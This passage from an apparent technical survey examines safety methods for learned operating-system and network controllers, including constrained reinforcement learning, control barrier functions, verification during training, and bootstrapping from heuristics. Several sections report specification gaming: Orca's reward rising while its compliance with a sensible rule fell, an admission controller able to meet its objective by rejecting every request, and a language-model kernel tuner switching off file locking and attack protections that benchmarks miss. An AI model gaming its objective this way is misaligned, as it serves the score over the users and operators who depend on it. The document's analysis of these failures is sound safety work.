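When a monitor can change a policy, a program may gain from making the policy fail. For example, suppose a drive under the LinnOS rule receives 1,000 requests a second. Ordinary programs send 900, of which 27 end in false submits, and a hostile program sends the other 100. If the hostile program can make the model wrongly predict a fast answer for 24 of its requests, the total reaches 51, or 5.1%, and the guardrail switches the model off for every program on the machine.

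An attacker can also exploit retraining. Each round uses computing time, and the new training data includes the attacker's own requests, so the next model may suit those requests at the expense of everyone else's. Saxena, Chen and colleagues say that retraining needs protection from such abuse but do not propose a method.

Limiting retraining to once a day would cap the overhead. But an attacker could trigger that retraining just before the workload really changed, leaving the outdated model in use until the next day. Counting false submits separately for each program would help more, because the kernel could exclude a suspicious program's requests from both the rule and the training data. The kernel would then need a way to tell a hostile program from a legitimate one with unusual requests, because excluding the legitimate one may remove the training data the model needs most.

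## Constraints in the objective and formal verification

A safety monitor corrects a controller that has already learned to do something harmful. A designer can also write a safety limit into the learning problem, so that training searches for the best policy within that limit.

*Towards Safe Load Balancing based on Control Barrier Functions and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dinh, Quang and Leguay, 2024) gives an example of why constraints in the objective are useful. A controller that spreads network traffic over several links may be rewarded for low delay. It can then raise its reward by overloading a link, because the network drops some of the traffic and the rest arrives sooner. One earlier remedy subtracted a penalty for dropped traffic from the reward, but engineers had to tune its weight by hand for each network.

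### A limit in place of a weight

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward *r* and adds a separate cost *c*, with a limit *d* on the cost:

maximise E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

subject to E[ c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + … ] ≤ d

For a service-level objective, the cost could be 1 when a request misses its target and 0 otherwise. On a server that runs continuously, discounting by γ gives later violations almost no weight. At γ = 0.99, a violation 1,000 steps after the start counts for about 0.004% of one at the start, so with one decision a second, an outage after 17 minutes would hardly affect the constraint. Designers therefore often use the long-run average cost, which makes *d* the share of requests that may miss the target, such as 1%.

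The usual way to solve such a problem is to combine both parts in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L = expected return − λ (expected cost − d)

Here λ is a multiplier, not an arrival rate as in the queueing examples. The learner changes the policy to raise L, and after each round of measurements a second rule changes λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (cost − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose the limit is 1%, the measured violation rate is 4% and η is 10. Then λ rises by 10 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 0.3, and the penalty for each violation rises by the same amount. If the violation rate falls below 1%, λ decreases, but never below zero.

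The multiplier serves the same purpose as the weight in a weighted sum, but the algorithm finds its value. The designer still has to choose *d*, but a limit such as "at most 1% of requests may be late" is easier to discuss with the owner of a service than a weight such as "each late request reduces the reward by 0.3". Dinh and colleagues credit Kamri and co-authors with the first use of this approach in load balancing, in 2021, to limit dropped traffic.

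Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in 2017, enforces the limit at each policy update. The algorithm considers only policies close to the current one and picks the one with the highest estimated return whose estimated cost stays within *d*. It stays close because the estimates come from the current policy's data and become unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently. Errors in the estimates can still push the new policy over the limit. If the current policy exceeds the limit, the update reduces the cost first.

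### What a 1% limit allows

A constraint on an average does not limit how the violations are distributed. If traffic is steady, a 1% limit allows a service to fail completely for one hour in every hundred, to fail for 36 seconds of every hour, or to never answer the same 1% of customers on time. The long job that starved in the earlier scheduling example was one job in 9,001, so it would use up hardly any of the allowance.

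Counting violations also ignores how severe each one is. Once a request is late, delaying it further adds no penalty, as with a reward based on the 99th percentile. If delaying requests saves power or helps other requests, a controller that maximises its reward will tend to delay the full 1% of requests that are allowed to be late.

A designer can set separate limits for each customer and each short period, but then there is less data for checking each limit. A policy with a true violation rate of exactly 1% will show two or more violations in about 26% of periods with 100 requests. The algorithm would raise the multiplier after each of those periods, even though the policy was within its limit.

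### Why training breaks the limit

The multiplier usually starts at or near zero, so the constraint has little effect on learning at first. The multiplier rises only after the system has measured violations. If the controller in the example needs λ = 3 before it obeys the limit, and violations stay at 4% until then, λ takes ten updates to reach 3.

The update rule does bound the total excess cost, summed over all updates. Each update changes λ by at least η (cost − d), so if λ starts at zero, the total can't be larger than the final λ divided by η. In the example, the bound is 3/10 = 0.3, or ten updates at 3 percentage points above the limit. But it would also permit a single update with 31% violations.

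The multiplier also rises much faster than it falls. With a 1% limit and η = 10, a period of complete failure raises λ by 9.9, while a period without violations lowers it by only 0.1, so undoing one complete failure takes 99 periods without violations. For much of that time the controller may be far too cautious, and once λ has fallen enough, the controller may start to break the limit again. A smaller η makes these swings smaller but leaves the controller above the limit for longer at the start.

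The learner also cannot know in advance which actions will violate a constraint. Dinh and colleagues therefore describe Lagrangian methods and Constrained Policy Optimization as giving only "soft" guarantees while the controller explores. An operator can accept that when training in a simulator, but on a live server, users would experience the violations the controller learns from.

### Control barrier functions

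A control barrier function is meant to keep the system safe at every step, including during training. The designer defines a function h(s) that measures the remaining safety margin in state *s*, with h ≥ 0 in all safe states. Every action must then lead to a next state *s′* that satisfies

h(s′) ≥ (1 − κ) h(s), with 0 < κ ≤ 1

Each step preserves at least a fixed share of the margin h, so if h starts at or above zero, it never falls below zero. Suppose a queue must not exceed 100 requests, so h is 100 minus the queue length, and κ is 0.2. At 50 waiting requests, the margin is 50 and must be at least 40 after the next step, so the queue may grow by at most 10. At 90 requests it may grow by at most 2, and at 100 it may not grow at all. If the controller proposes an action that would break the inequality, a safety layer replaces it with the closest action that satisfies it.

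Like a shield computed from a model, this method has to predict the next state, and it has the same difficulty with unlimited arrivals.

Dinh and colleagues at Huawei combined a simplified barrier with deep reinforcement learning. They simulated a company with a headquarters and three branches, connected by a private line and the internet. For each pair of sites, the controller decides what share of the traffic takes each route. Its reward falls as the average delay or the load on the busiest link rises.

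The barrier in this system checks only that no link carries more than its capacity, not how the margin changes over time. This check takes simple arithmetic if the traffic and the capacities are known. When a proposed split would overload a link, a search program generates up to 20,000 variations that move traffic from busier routes to quieter ones. It picks the variation closest to the original proposal that overloads no link. If it finds none, it picks the one with the lowest maximum load, which may still be unsafe. Dinh and colleagues therefore call the result "quasi-guaranteed" to be safe, although they claim hard guarantees elsewhere.

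Without the barrier, two standard learners overloaded links early in training, and one did so severely again around episode 6,000. With the barrier, the best version of the search prevented all dropped traffic during training. Proximal policy optimisation with the barrier came close to the optimal delay, which the researchers computed separately. The other learner, an off-policy method, produced many delay spikes under the same barrier, so an algorithm that stays within its limits may still perform badly.

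After training, even the learners without a barrier stayed within capacity on 100 test samples of traffic, so the barrier was mainly useful during exploration in this experiment. The experiment was also an easy case because the simulated controller knew the traffic exactly. On a real network, a surge between two decisions could overload a link that had passed the check.

The search is slow for an operating system. It took less than 0.1 seconds to find a safe action on a graphics processor and more than 11 seconds on an ordinary processor. The graphics processor is fast enough for a network controller that acts once a second, but a kernel would need a much simpler check.

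### Staying close to settings that worked

For some limits, no formula predicts whether an action will break them. A server's power draw, for example, depends on the program it runs and on that program's input. *SCOPE* (Kim, Pervaiz and colleagues, 2022) recorded which hardware settings kept one data-processing program under a power limit, then used the same settings for another program. The second program exceeded the limit 32 times and took 190 seconds. With settings chosen for that program, it finished in 142 seconds and never exceeded the limit. Changing only a program's input, while keeping the amount of data the same, caused 20 violations.

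SCOPE therefore learns while the program runs. It isn't a reinforcement-learning controller. It uses Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts how a setting will behave from measurements of similar settings. It chooses the processor frequency, the frequency of the shared parts of the chip, the number of processors and cores, and whether each core runs two threads at once, which gives 1,920 combinations. The aim is to finish the program quickly without exceeding the power limit. SCOPE starts from a setting that a person knows to be safe and repeats these steps:

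1. Measure power and progress once a second. If power exceeds the limit, stop measuring and go to the next step at once.
2. List the untried settings within a fixed distance of the most recent safe one.
3. Predict the power draw of each and keep those that should stay under the limit.
4. Switch to the setting with the best predicted progress. If step 3 left none, switch to the one with the lowest predicted power.

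Kim and colleagues tested SCOPE on a real cluster with four worker machines and 12 programs for Apache Spark, a data-processing system. SCOPE broke the power limit less often than every practical alternative except leaving the starting setting unchanged.

| Alternative | How it chose settings | Its violation rate compared with SCOPE's |
|---|---|---|
| RAPL | Intel's built-in power limiter, which changes only frequencies | 54.1 times |
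| Bayesian optimisation | Looked for speed and ignored power | 45.9 times |
| StageOPT | Learned a safe set first, then stopped updating it | 11.9 times |
| Offline models | Learned from half of all settings in advance | 3.6 times |
| SCOPE without the distance rule | Considered all untried settings | 1.4 times |

The two largest figures are misleading. RAPL could not reach the lowest power limits in the test by changing frequencies alone, so it violated them constantly, and Bayesian optimisation did not take any limit into account. StageOPT, a safe-exploration method from outside computing, is a fairer comparison. SCOPE also ran the programs 1.11 times as fast as StageOPT did. The last row isolates the effect of staying close to a safe setting, which helps modestly. Most of the improvement over StageOPT seems to come from updating predictions throughout the run.

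The distance rule assumes that similar settings behave similarly. This assumption is reasonable for power, because one more core usually adds only a little. It fails for response time near a resource cliff like those in the OSML experiments, where the rule would treat losing one cache way as a small and therefore safe step.

### Verifying the controller while it trains

SCOPE predicts from samples, which can miss an input on which the controller fails. Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. Traditionally, verifiers run after training and report only whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the designer has to retrain the controller without knowing how close it came to satisfying the property. In its post for SIGOPS, the LDOS team describes two systems that use verifiers or analytical models to guide the learner during training.

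The first controls network congestion. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, and *Canopy* (EuroSys 2026) describes the final one. Both build on Orca, an existing reinforcement-learning controller that adjusts the congestion window, which is the amount of data a sender may have in transit at once. Linux's default algorithm computes a window, and Orca multiplies it by a factor between a quarter and four.

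Yang and colleagues found that Orca sometimes behaved badly even in simple conditions. In one test, the link had spare capacity and the default algorithm suggested a window above 100, but Orca kept cutting the window to below 50. In another, random errors of up to 5% in the measured delay made Orca send far too slowly.

The researchers wrote down two properties that a sensible controller should have:

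- *Performance.* If recent queueing delays were all in the top quarter of their range, the controller must not enlarge the window. If they were all in the bottom quarter, it must not shrink the window.
- *Robustness.* An error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

To check a property, the verifier passes intervals of inputs through the neural network instead of single values. For example, if one step computes 2*x* − 3*y*, and *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1, the result lies between −3 and 2. The verifier repeats this for every layer until it has an interval that contains every window the controller could choose.

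This interval can be wider than necessary. If two neurons hold the same value *x*, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0. The verifier treats the two as independent and reports an interval from −1 to 1. The extra width can therefore prevent it from proving a property that holds, but any property it does prove is true. Dividing the inputs into smaller ranges gives tighter intervals but takes more computation.

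The learner's score is the share of the output interval that satisfies the property. For example, if the controller must not enlarge the window and the verifier finds that the change lies between −30 and +10, three quarters of the interval is acceptable, so the score is 0.75. An interval from −30 to 0 scores 1 and counts as a proof. This score can give the learner more information than a yes or no. But under the published formula, intervals from 5 to 10 and from 500 to 1,000 both score 0, so the learner can't tell which is worse when the whole interval violates the property.

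Yang and colleagues first state the task as a constrained problem, in which the controller must satisfy the property fully. They then simplify it to a weighted sum, with 75% of the weight on Orca's reward and 25% on the verifier's score. The property is then no longer a strict requirement, and the controller may learn to satisfy it less fully in exchange for higher throughput. They acknowledge that training does not guarantee a controller that satisfies the property on all inputs.

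In the 2024 experiments, the controllers ran on a modified Linux kernel and sent data over emulated links with 22 patterns of available bandwidth, four of them recorded from real networks. The verifier could prove that the controllers followed the performance rule for high delays in 50% to 66% of time steps and the rule for low delays in 62% to 71%, which was 1.8 to 6.5 times as often as for Orca. It could prove robustness in 44% to 70% of steps, compared with fewer than 5% for Orca.

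The new controller also had a lower measured 95th-percentile queueing delay than Orca, by 7% to 38% on links with small buffers and 29% to 78% on links with large ones. When the researchers added measurement errors, Orca's use of the available bandwidth fell by up to 18% and the new controller's by at most 2%. With verification, training took almost five times as long.

The training records also contain direct evidence of reward misspecification. As Orca trained on its own reward, that reward rose but the verifier's score for the performance property fell. Orca became less likely to follow a rule that its users would probably take for granted.

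### Bounding response times

The properties in Canopy describe a single decision. They don't guarantee that delays will stay low, because delays also depend on how the network responds. The second system, Galileo, is designed to bound the response time itself. It manages applications made up of many small services, which may call one another to answer a request. The LDOS team presented Galileo in May 2026, and Saxena, Vipat and colleagues explain how it works in *Towards Performance Robustness for Microservices*.

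Galileo's certificate is the largest 99th-percentile response time that could occur if requests to every service arrived faster and every service worked more slowly, each by up to a small fraction δ. If the certificate is below the service-level objective, Galileo classifies the application as robust.

Small changes matter because response times rise sharply when a service has little spare capacity. In the standard queueing model that Galileo uses, a service that can finish 120 requests a second and receives 100 takes an average of 1/(120 − 100) seconds, or 50 milliseconds, per request. If capacity falls by 5% to 114 and load rises by 5% to 105, the average rises to 111 milliseconds. If both change by 10%, the service receives 110 requests a second but can finish only 108, so the queue grows without limit. On a real test application, Saxena, Vipat and colleagues saw the 99th-percentile response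 time rise tenfold when load increased from 700 to 800 requests a second.

Measuring both rates for every service would slow the application down, so Galileo estimates their effect from response times alone. It fits a probability distribution to the response times of the last minute. Then it makes ten small random changes to the controls, such as the processor time each service gets, and measures how the distribution shifts in the 20 seconds after each one. It extrapolates linearly from these shifts to the worst case. The whole cycle takes about 210 seconds and is itself a mild form of exploration on the running system.

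The learner gets three kinds of feedback:

- a large penalty if the certificate predicted for its proposed action exceeds the objective;
- a replacement action, which Galileo finds by adding resources or admitting fewer requests until the predicted certificate is low enough;
- a graded term in the reward, which depends on how far the certificate after the action lies from the objective.

Saxena, Vipat and colleagues added Galileo to two existing learned controllers and tested them on a 64-core cluster, using two benchmark applications and request patterns recorded at Alibaba. The latency objective was 100 milliseconds. When Galileo was added to the first controller, which decides how many cores each service gets, one application had 98.4% to 99.4% fewer violations, depending on the type of request, and the other had 49% to 76% fewer. When another job competed for the processors, the reductions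 were 75% to 98% for the first application and 5% to 33% for the second.

Galileo used up to 22% more cores on average, so part of the improvement came from the extra cores. Better timing also contributed. In one example, Galileo added cores when response times began to rise, while the original controller waited more than six minutes longer. A version that used the measured 99th percentile instead of the certificate still had nearly 5% violations, which suggests that looking ahead helped.

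### Proofs about a model

A proof about a model of the system may not hold for the real machine, but this limitation affects the two systems differently. Canopy's verifier examines the neural network itself, whose weights are completely known, so a proof about its output is a proof about the real controller. However, the proof shows only that the controller follows a rule, not that the rule keeps delays low. The verifier also varies only the delay and fixes the other inputs, such as throughput, at their current measured values.

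Galileo's claim is more useful but depends much more on its model. The model assumes that requests arrive at random, conditions are stable while Galileo collects its samples, and changes are small enough for a straight-line estimate. Saxena, Vipat and colleagues checked the certificates against more than 250 hours of operation, excluding periods when the request rate changed drastically. The certificate was at least as high as the worst observed 99th percentile in 93% to 97% of the conditions tested for changes of up to 5%, and in 75% to 93% for changes of up to 20%.

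The certificates could also be far too high. For one type of request and changes of up to 10%, they averaged 3.2 to 9.7 times the worst value observed, depending on δ. An operator who trusts such a certificate pays for cores that the application doesn't need. Because the bounds can fail in up to a quarter of cases, "forecast" would be a more accurate term than "certificate" in ordinary usage.

The system can keep checking itself after deployment. Galileo regularly recomputes its certificates, which Saxena, Vipat and colleagues say limits the effect of errors in the model. The LDOS team plans to combine verified policies with kernel guardrails that monitor performance and safety while the policy runs.

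The reply is strongest when a monitor can test a proof's assumptions. If a certificate covers request rates up to 5% above the current one, a counter can detect an 8% rise within seconds, and a fallback can take over before a long queue forms. A slowdown caused by another program is harder to catch, because the first sign may be a change in response times. By then the harm has begun, and Galileo's own estimates may be three minutes old. Monitoring can't undo permanent losses, so the proof has to be right in advance when such losses are possible.

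The two approaches probably work better together, since verification reduces how often a monitor has to act. But the LDOS researchers have published separate tests of their verifiers and their guardrails, so no one has yet measured how much of the gap the combination closes.

### Constraints that measure the wrong thing

A constraint is as easy to misspecify as a reward. The second controller in the Galileo experiments decides how many requests to admit. Its service-level objective counts only admitted requests, so a controller could satisfy it by rejecting every request. Galileo reduced the controller's violations by up to 60%, but the average rate of admitted requests fell by 40% in one application and 35% in the other.

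The barrier in the load-balancing study allows any load up to a link's full capacity. Under the study's delay formula, data waits 100 times as long on a link at 99% of capacity as on an empty one. The reward discourages such loads, but the barrier does not prevent them.

A controller can provably satisfy a property and still perform poorly if the property is badly chosen. The controller from *C3* used 7.5% less bandwidth than Orca on links with large buffers and rapidly changing capacity. Yang and colleagues trace this to the rule that the controller should react to free capacity only after the queue has drained below a fixed threshold. A complete proof would have confirmed that the controller always followed this rule, including on links where doing so wastes capacity.

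Adding a second constraint, such as a minimum share of requests to admit, would stop a controller from rejecting every request. But during an overload, there may be no policy that satisfies both limits. If 4% of requests unavoidably miss their target, the multiplier λ from the first example keeps rising by 0.3 per update. After 1,000 updates it has risen by 300, and the reward hardly influences the policy. Once the overload ends, λ can fall by at most 0.1 per update, so it needs at least 3,000 updates to return to its old value. A cap on λ would shorten the recovery, but the designer would then have to choose the maximum penalty for a violation, which is the weight that the constraint was supposed to replace.

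## Learning before deployment and limiting what the controller may change

Shields, monitors and constraints have to handle whatever a learning controller does on a live machine. A designer can reduce the number of harmful actions these safeguards need to catch by having the controller do most of its learning before deployment, or by limiting what it may change.

### What an untrained controller costs

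Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *AWARE*, applied reinforcement learning to autoscaling, which means changing how many copies of a service run and how much processor time and memory each copy may use. Qiu and colleagues began by measuring the harm an untrained controller does. They ran 16 typical cloud workloads on a five-machine testbed, with request patterns recorded at Microsoft Azure in 2021, and compared an actor-critic controller with the rule-based scalers of Kubernetes. The controller's reward was

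r = α · n · SP + (1 − α) · (sum of the utilisations of the *n* resources)

SP is 1 if the service meets its service-level objective (SLO). Otherwise it is the target divided by the measured latency, so a service that takes 200 milliseconds against a target of 100 has an SP of 0.5.

| Training episodes | SLO violations, compared with the rules | Processor utilisation, compared with the rules |
|---|---|---|
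| 1–100 | 56.1 times as many | 32.3% lower |
| 101–200 | 22.2 times | 42.9% lower |
| 201–300 | 12.7 times | 22.1% lower |
| 301–400 | 10.1 times | 10.0% lower |

The controller caused roughly 505 violations before it caught up with the rules. The rules caused about five violations per 100 episodes, so they would have caused 20 over the same period. The controller also wasted more of the hardware, because it gave services too little at some moments and too much at others.

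### Bootstrapping from a heuristic

AWARE lets the existing heuristic run the service while the controller learns from the records:

1. In offline mode, the Kubernetes rules make every decision. AWARE records the states, actions and rewards, and the controller trains on them without touching the service.
2. When the controller's reward reaches the level of the rules, it takes over and continues to learn by trial.
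3. When its recent rewards are high and steady enough, learning stops and the policy runs unchanged.
4. If the rewards later fall or become erratic, learning resumes. For an important service, the operator can put the rules back in charge during this time.

Qiu and colleagues report that bootstrapping reduced SLO violations during training by a factor of 16.9 and raised processor utilisation by 47.5%. If that factor applied to the 505 violations above, about 30 would remain, still more than the rules would have caused. The switch in step 2 is also uncertain, because the controller has not yet made a live decision at that point and its reward can only be estimated.

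A new workload causes a similar problem. When the researchers moved a trained controller from one application to another, its reward fell by 45.6% on average and took about 230 episodes to recover. AWARE therefore uses meta-learning, training a second network on many applications. This network condenses the most successful recent episodes into an embedding, a short list of numbers that is similar for similar workloads. The controller receives the embedding as an extra input that indicates what kind of workload it is managing.

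The controller adapted 5.5 times faster with the embedding than with the earlier method, a speedup that would reduce 230 episodes to about 42. The embedding works only if the new workload resembles some of the training workloads. In *Cloud Systems Management with Efficient and Robust Online Learning*, Qiu (2024) later extended the idea to other controllers, including SmartOverclock.

### What recorded data leaves out

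A log shows results only for actions that were taken. If a rule always adds a server when utilisation reaches 80%, even a year of logs will contain no case in which the rule removed a server at that level. A neural network trained on the log will still produce an estimate for that action.

Q-learning makes this worse because it picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the log contains one action for some state, with a return of 5, and the network estimates returns of 3.1, 7.8, 4.2 and 6.0 for four untried actions. The learner then picks the action rated 7.8, which may be disastrous. The error also spreads to earlier states. With γ = 0.9, a step that earns a reward of 1 and leads to this state gets a target of 1 + 0.9 × 7.8 = 8.02, whereas the logged return supports only 5.5. An offline learner can't correct the estimate by trying the action, as a live learner would.

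AWARE trains an additional model on the log to steer the controller towards actions the log contains. This removes many of the wild guesses but keeps the controller close to what the heuristic already does. The controller can learn which of the heuristic's choices worked best in each situation, but it needs live learning to discover anything new.

A learner can also draw false conclusions about actions that the logs do contain. A service might run on 2 servers at night, with 1,000 requests a second and a latency of 20 milliseconds, and on 10 servers at noon, with 5,000 requests a second and a latency of 40 milliseconds. Without the request rate as an input, a learner would conclude that extra servers slow the service down. Adding the request rate to the state fixes this example, but the same kind of error can occur when an operator adds servers before an advertised sale, because no counter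 records the information behind that decision.

Random actions in the log would help with both problems, but someone would have to take them on a live system.

### Imitating decisions about processor sharing

Logs are more informative for some decisions than for others. Cloud providers often promise customers more processor cores than a server has, because few customers use everything they rent. *ProtoRAIL* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a server with 60 physical cores and three virtual machines of 16 virtual cores each. Microsoft counts a virtual core as 1.2 physical cores, so the machines reserve 57.6 of the 60. The 99th percentiles of their use are only 6, 12 and 8 virtual cores, or 31.2 physical cores in total, so about 28 cores stay idle.

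A policy for this problem chooses the ratio of allocated to requested cores. Too high a ratio leaves cores idle, while too low a ratio makes customers' programs wait for a core whenever several machines are busy at once.

An earlier system used online reinforcement learning for this decision. The Microsoft team writes that, with that approach, it is difficult to train on a real environment, design a reward when feedback is rare and late, and keep the risk low when constrained learning may not converge. The year before, *COIN* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2024) also described standard reinforcement learning as difficult to deploy on real systems.

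ProtoRAIL instead uses imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded decisions without a reward or trials. The model compares a virtual machine's usage over time with a small set of typical patterns, called prototypes. Each prototype has its own policy for the ratio, and the model averages these policies, giving more weight to the prototypes that the machine most resembles. Experts can approve, reject, merge or split the prototypes, and their votes change how strongly each prototype counts in training. About six questions to the experts were enough. A language model was as good as people at judging whether general patterns matched, but worse at judging risk.

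Recorded data suits this decision because the log shows how much each customer used. A machine that had 16 cores and never used more than 6 would probably have used 6 if given 8. The team can therefore replay old records to test a ratio that nobody has tried. This doesn't work for a customer who used every available core, because the log doesn't show how many more they needed. SmartHarvest discarded such readings for the same reason.

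The team replayed two weeks of processor use from Microsoft's internal services. ProtoRAIL saved 20.5% of core hours and underestimated demand 0.2% of the time, compared with 5.2% and 7% for the heuristic in use. Wang, Das and colleagues, whose abstract also draws on real deployments, report savings of about 7% to 10% of stranded resources and a risk at least 90 times lower. In May 2025 the system was running on some of Microsoft's internal services, and pilot studies were under way for the rest.

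This is one of the few learned policies here that have been deployed on working services, apart from the small machine-learning models that ran inside Puffer, and it involves no live reinforcement learning. However, a policy that learns by imitation reproduces the mistakes in its examples. It also can't detect changes in demand from its own decisions, so someone has to collect new records and retrain it.

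### Adjusting a heuristic's output

A designer can also keep a heuristic in place and let the learned component adjust its output within limits. In Orca, the congestion controller described earlier (Abbasloo, Yen and Chao, 2020), a neural network can scale the default algorithm's congestion window by a factor between a quarter and four.

The protection this gives depends on the width of the range. Suppose 100 packets in transit are just enough to fill a connection with a round trip of 20 milliseconds, and the default algorithm has found this value. Orca can choose anything from 25 to 400. At 25, the sender uses a quarter of the available bandwidth. At 400, the extra 300 packets wait in a queue, which adds 60 milliseconds to every round trip. If the default algorithm starts its next calculation from the adjusted value, cuts can also accumulate, so two reductions to a quarter leave a sixteenth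 of the original value.

The failures that Yang and colleagues found in 2024 all fit within this range. A range from 0.8 to 1.25 would limit a single cut to 20%. It would also prevent the network from helping much when the default is far too slow, and that help is the main reason to add a learned component.

### Tuning the weights of an existing scheduler

The controller in *Learning to Score* (March 2026) has even less influence over individual decisions, because it sets only the weights that a cluster scheduler gives its scoring functions. Schedulers such as the one in Kubernetes first filter out every machine that can't run a job, for example because it has too little memory. Scoring functions then rate the remaining machines, and the job goes to the one with the highest weighted total.

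In an invented example, machine A scores 0.9 for data locality because it already holds the job's data, but 0.3 for balance because it is busy. Machine B scores 0.2 for locality and 0.8 for balance. With equal weights, A wins by 1.2 to 1.0. If the controller doubles the weight for balance, B wins by 1.8 to 1.5. No set of weights can put the job on a machine that the filters removed, so the controller can't override this validity check.

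The controller starts with the scheduler's fixed weights, which give a score of r₀, and then tries four other sets. The score combines how long functions run, how long they wait and how many requests succeed. The controller receives no reward until the last trial, when it gets

reward = (best score in the trials − r₀) / r₀

This reward suits a simulator but would be dangerous on a live cluster, because it ignores every trial except the best. If r₀ is 0.5, trials that score 0.55, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.59 earn a reward of 20%. Trials that score 0.10, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.08 earn the same reward, although three of them would have hurt users. Tuning a live cluster would require a reward that also counts the bad trials.

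The researchers ran all their tests in a simulator of serverless computing, where a provider runs customers' short functions on demand. They trained the controller on three types of cluster and gave it only a coarse description of each, so it would not memorise details that would not apply elsewhere.

| Test (ten simulated experiments each) | Gain over fixed weights | Gain over the best other tuning method |
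|---|---|---|
| Clusters and workloads like those in training | 33% | 20% |
| New clusters, workloads and settings | 20% | 6% |

The 33% gain in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to familiar conditions. In new conditions, general-purpose search methods given the same number of trials did nearly as well without any training. All these gains depend on how well the simulator matches a real cluster.

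### Choosing kernel options with a language model

*TuneAgent* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to choose options for building a Linux kernel. The kernel has more than 18,000 such options, many of which depend on or exclude one another. The model works on one group of related options at a time, and the training environment allows only changes that respect these constraints.

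The reward has three parts:

- *Format.* The model earns 1 if its answer has the required structure and 0 otherwise.
- *Validity.* It earns 1 if the chosen values are legal for that type of option and 0 otherwise.
- *Performance.* Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimates how much the change would speed up the kernel.

Training at first rewards only format and validity, and adds performance later. For each decision, the model writes several candidate answers, and the update favours those that earn more than the group's average. The third part is a proxy reward, because building, starting and timing a new kernel for every candidate would take too long.

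The researchers then built the resulting kernels and ran them on real hardware. They counted a configuration as valid if the kernel compiled and started. The default kernel scored 627.2 on UnixBench, a standard set of speed tests.

| Reward used to train the larger model | UnixBench score | Valid configurations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 619.6 | 58.4% |
| Format | 643.8 | 62.2% |
| Format and performance | 654.3 | 63.3% |
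| Format and validity | 644.4 | 78.7% |
| All three | 662.2 | 93.8% |

The full reward made the kernel 5.6% faster than the default overall, though its score for shell commands fell by about 4%. The web server Nginx gained up to 51.8%, the PostgreSQL database 8.6% to 9.4% and the Redis database 1.5% to 3.8%. Adding GPT-4o-mini's estimates to the other two parts of the reward raised the measured score from 644.4 to 662.2, so the proxy seems to have helped on this benchmark. Lin and colleagues warn that it may be wrong for unfamiliar workloads or hardware.

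About one configuration in 16 still failed to compile or start, which does little harm if engineers try each kernel on a spare machine first. Losses that the tests don't measure are more worrying. Early in training, the untuned model switched off file locking, which programs use to avoid overwriting each other's data. The sample answer in TuneAgent's prompt also lists Linux's protections against speculative-execution attacks as an option that lowers the target. These attacks can expose one program's data to another. A kernel without the protections would compile, start and probably run faster, so it would pass every check in the experiment. An engineer can prevent this by removing such options from those the model may change.

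### Replacing the network with readable code

In PolicySmith, the framework by Dwivedula and colleagues that produced the cache rule described earlier, the learned policy is a short program. The search loop resembles AlphaEvolve's. Each round produces 25 candidate programs, and the two best so far serve as examples for the next round.

An engineer writes a template that specifies what a program receives and returns. For the cache, the program receives facts such as an object's size and number of uses, and returns a priority. Hand-written code then discards the object with the lowest priority. A checker rejects candidate programs that break the rules and sends the error messages back to the language model.

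The search for one cache rule took 20 rounds and 5.5 hours of processor time, and the language model cost about $7 for eight such searches. In the simulator, each of the eight rules matched or beat all 14 standard policies on the recording used to develop it. But on other recordings from the same collection, the best rule beat every standard policy only 64% of the time, and the worst only 14%. In both collections, an older policy called GDSF still had the best average.

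The researchers also tried the method on congestion control in the Linux kernel. They checked candidate programs with the kernel's eBPF verifier, which rejects programs that could crash the machine. Of 100 candidates, 63 passed at the first attempt and 19 more passed after the model received the error messages. Many of the rejected programs used floating-point arithmetic or could have divided by zero. The programs that passed were safe to run, but some performed poorly. On one emulated connection, the programs that passed used between 23% and 98% of the bandwidth, with average queueing delays from 2 to 40 milliseconds.

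Like AlphaEvolve's scheduling heuristic, a program of this kind does not explore while it runs, and engineers can read and debug it. It also runs faster than a large neural network. However, engineers reading the published cache rule can see that it subtracts 15 points from any object with fewer than three uses, but they cannot tell from the code why the number is 15 or when it would stop being right.

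The search still maximises a score, so a flawed evaluator can produce the reward hacking described earlier. The eBPF verifier would not detect a hack, because a program can be safe to run and still serve the wrong goal.

The program is also tailored to the workload on which it was developed. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that a monitor could start a new search when performance drops, while the old program keeps running. They leave it to other systems to detect when conditions have changed. Some changes, such as new disks, are obvious, but a cloud provider may not notice when a customer's application starts to behave differently.

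### Comparing the options

| Option | Still learned live | Performance given up | Main risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping (AWARE) | Everything after the controller matches the rules | Any improvement on the rules during offline training | Exploration, especially on new workloads |
| Imitation (ProtoRAIL) | Nothing | Strategies missing from the records | Copied mistakes, changed demand |
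| Adjusting a heuristic (Orca) | Nothing, if training ends before deployment | Gains that need a larger adjustment | Bad choices within the range |
| Tuning weights (*Learning to Score*) | Nothing in a simulator, four trials per set-up on a live cluster | Strategies that the scoring functions can't express | Harmful trials, errors in the simulator |
| Kernel options (TuneAgent) | Nothing | Adjustment while the machine runs | Losses that the benchmark doesn't measure |
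| Readable code (PolicySmith) | Nothing | Adaptation until the next search | A flawed score, changed workloads |

These projects used different systems and measures, so their gains can't be ranked. The entries for performance given up are inferred from the designs, because none of the projects compared its restricted controller with an unrestricted one that had enough time to learn.

There is little reason to learn on the live machine when a workload stays much the same for weeks, since an offline search can be rerun or an imitator retrained between changes. The case for live learning is stronger when conditions change within hours and nobody can record them in advance. Even then, the controller doesn't have to learn a whole policy. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest building a library of generated heuristics, from which a run-time system picks one.

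Such a system has much less to learn. If the library contains eight heuristics and the best is 20% faster than the others, then by the earlier estimate the system would need about 390 independent measurements of each, which would take 26 minutes in total at two measurements a second. Each trial would also use a program that engineers had already read and tested. They would still have to test the switching between heuristics, as they would test the switching between a learner and its fallback.
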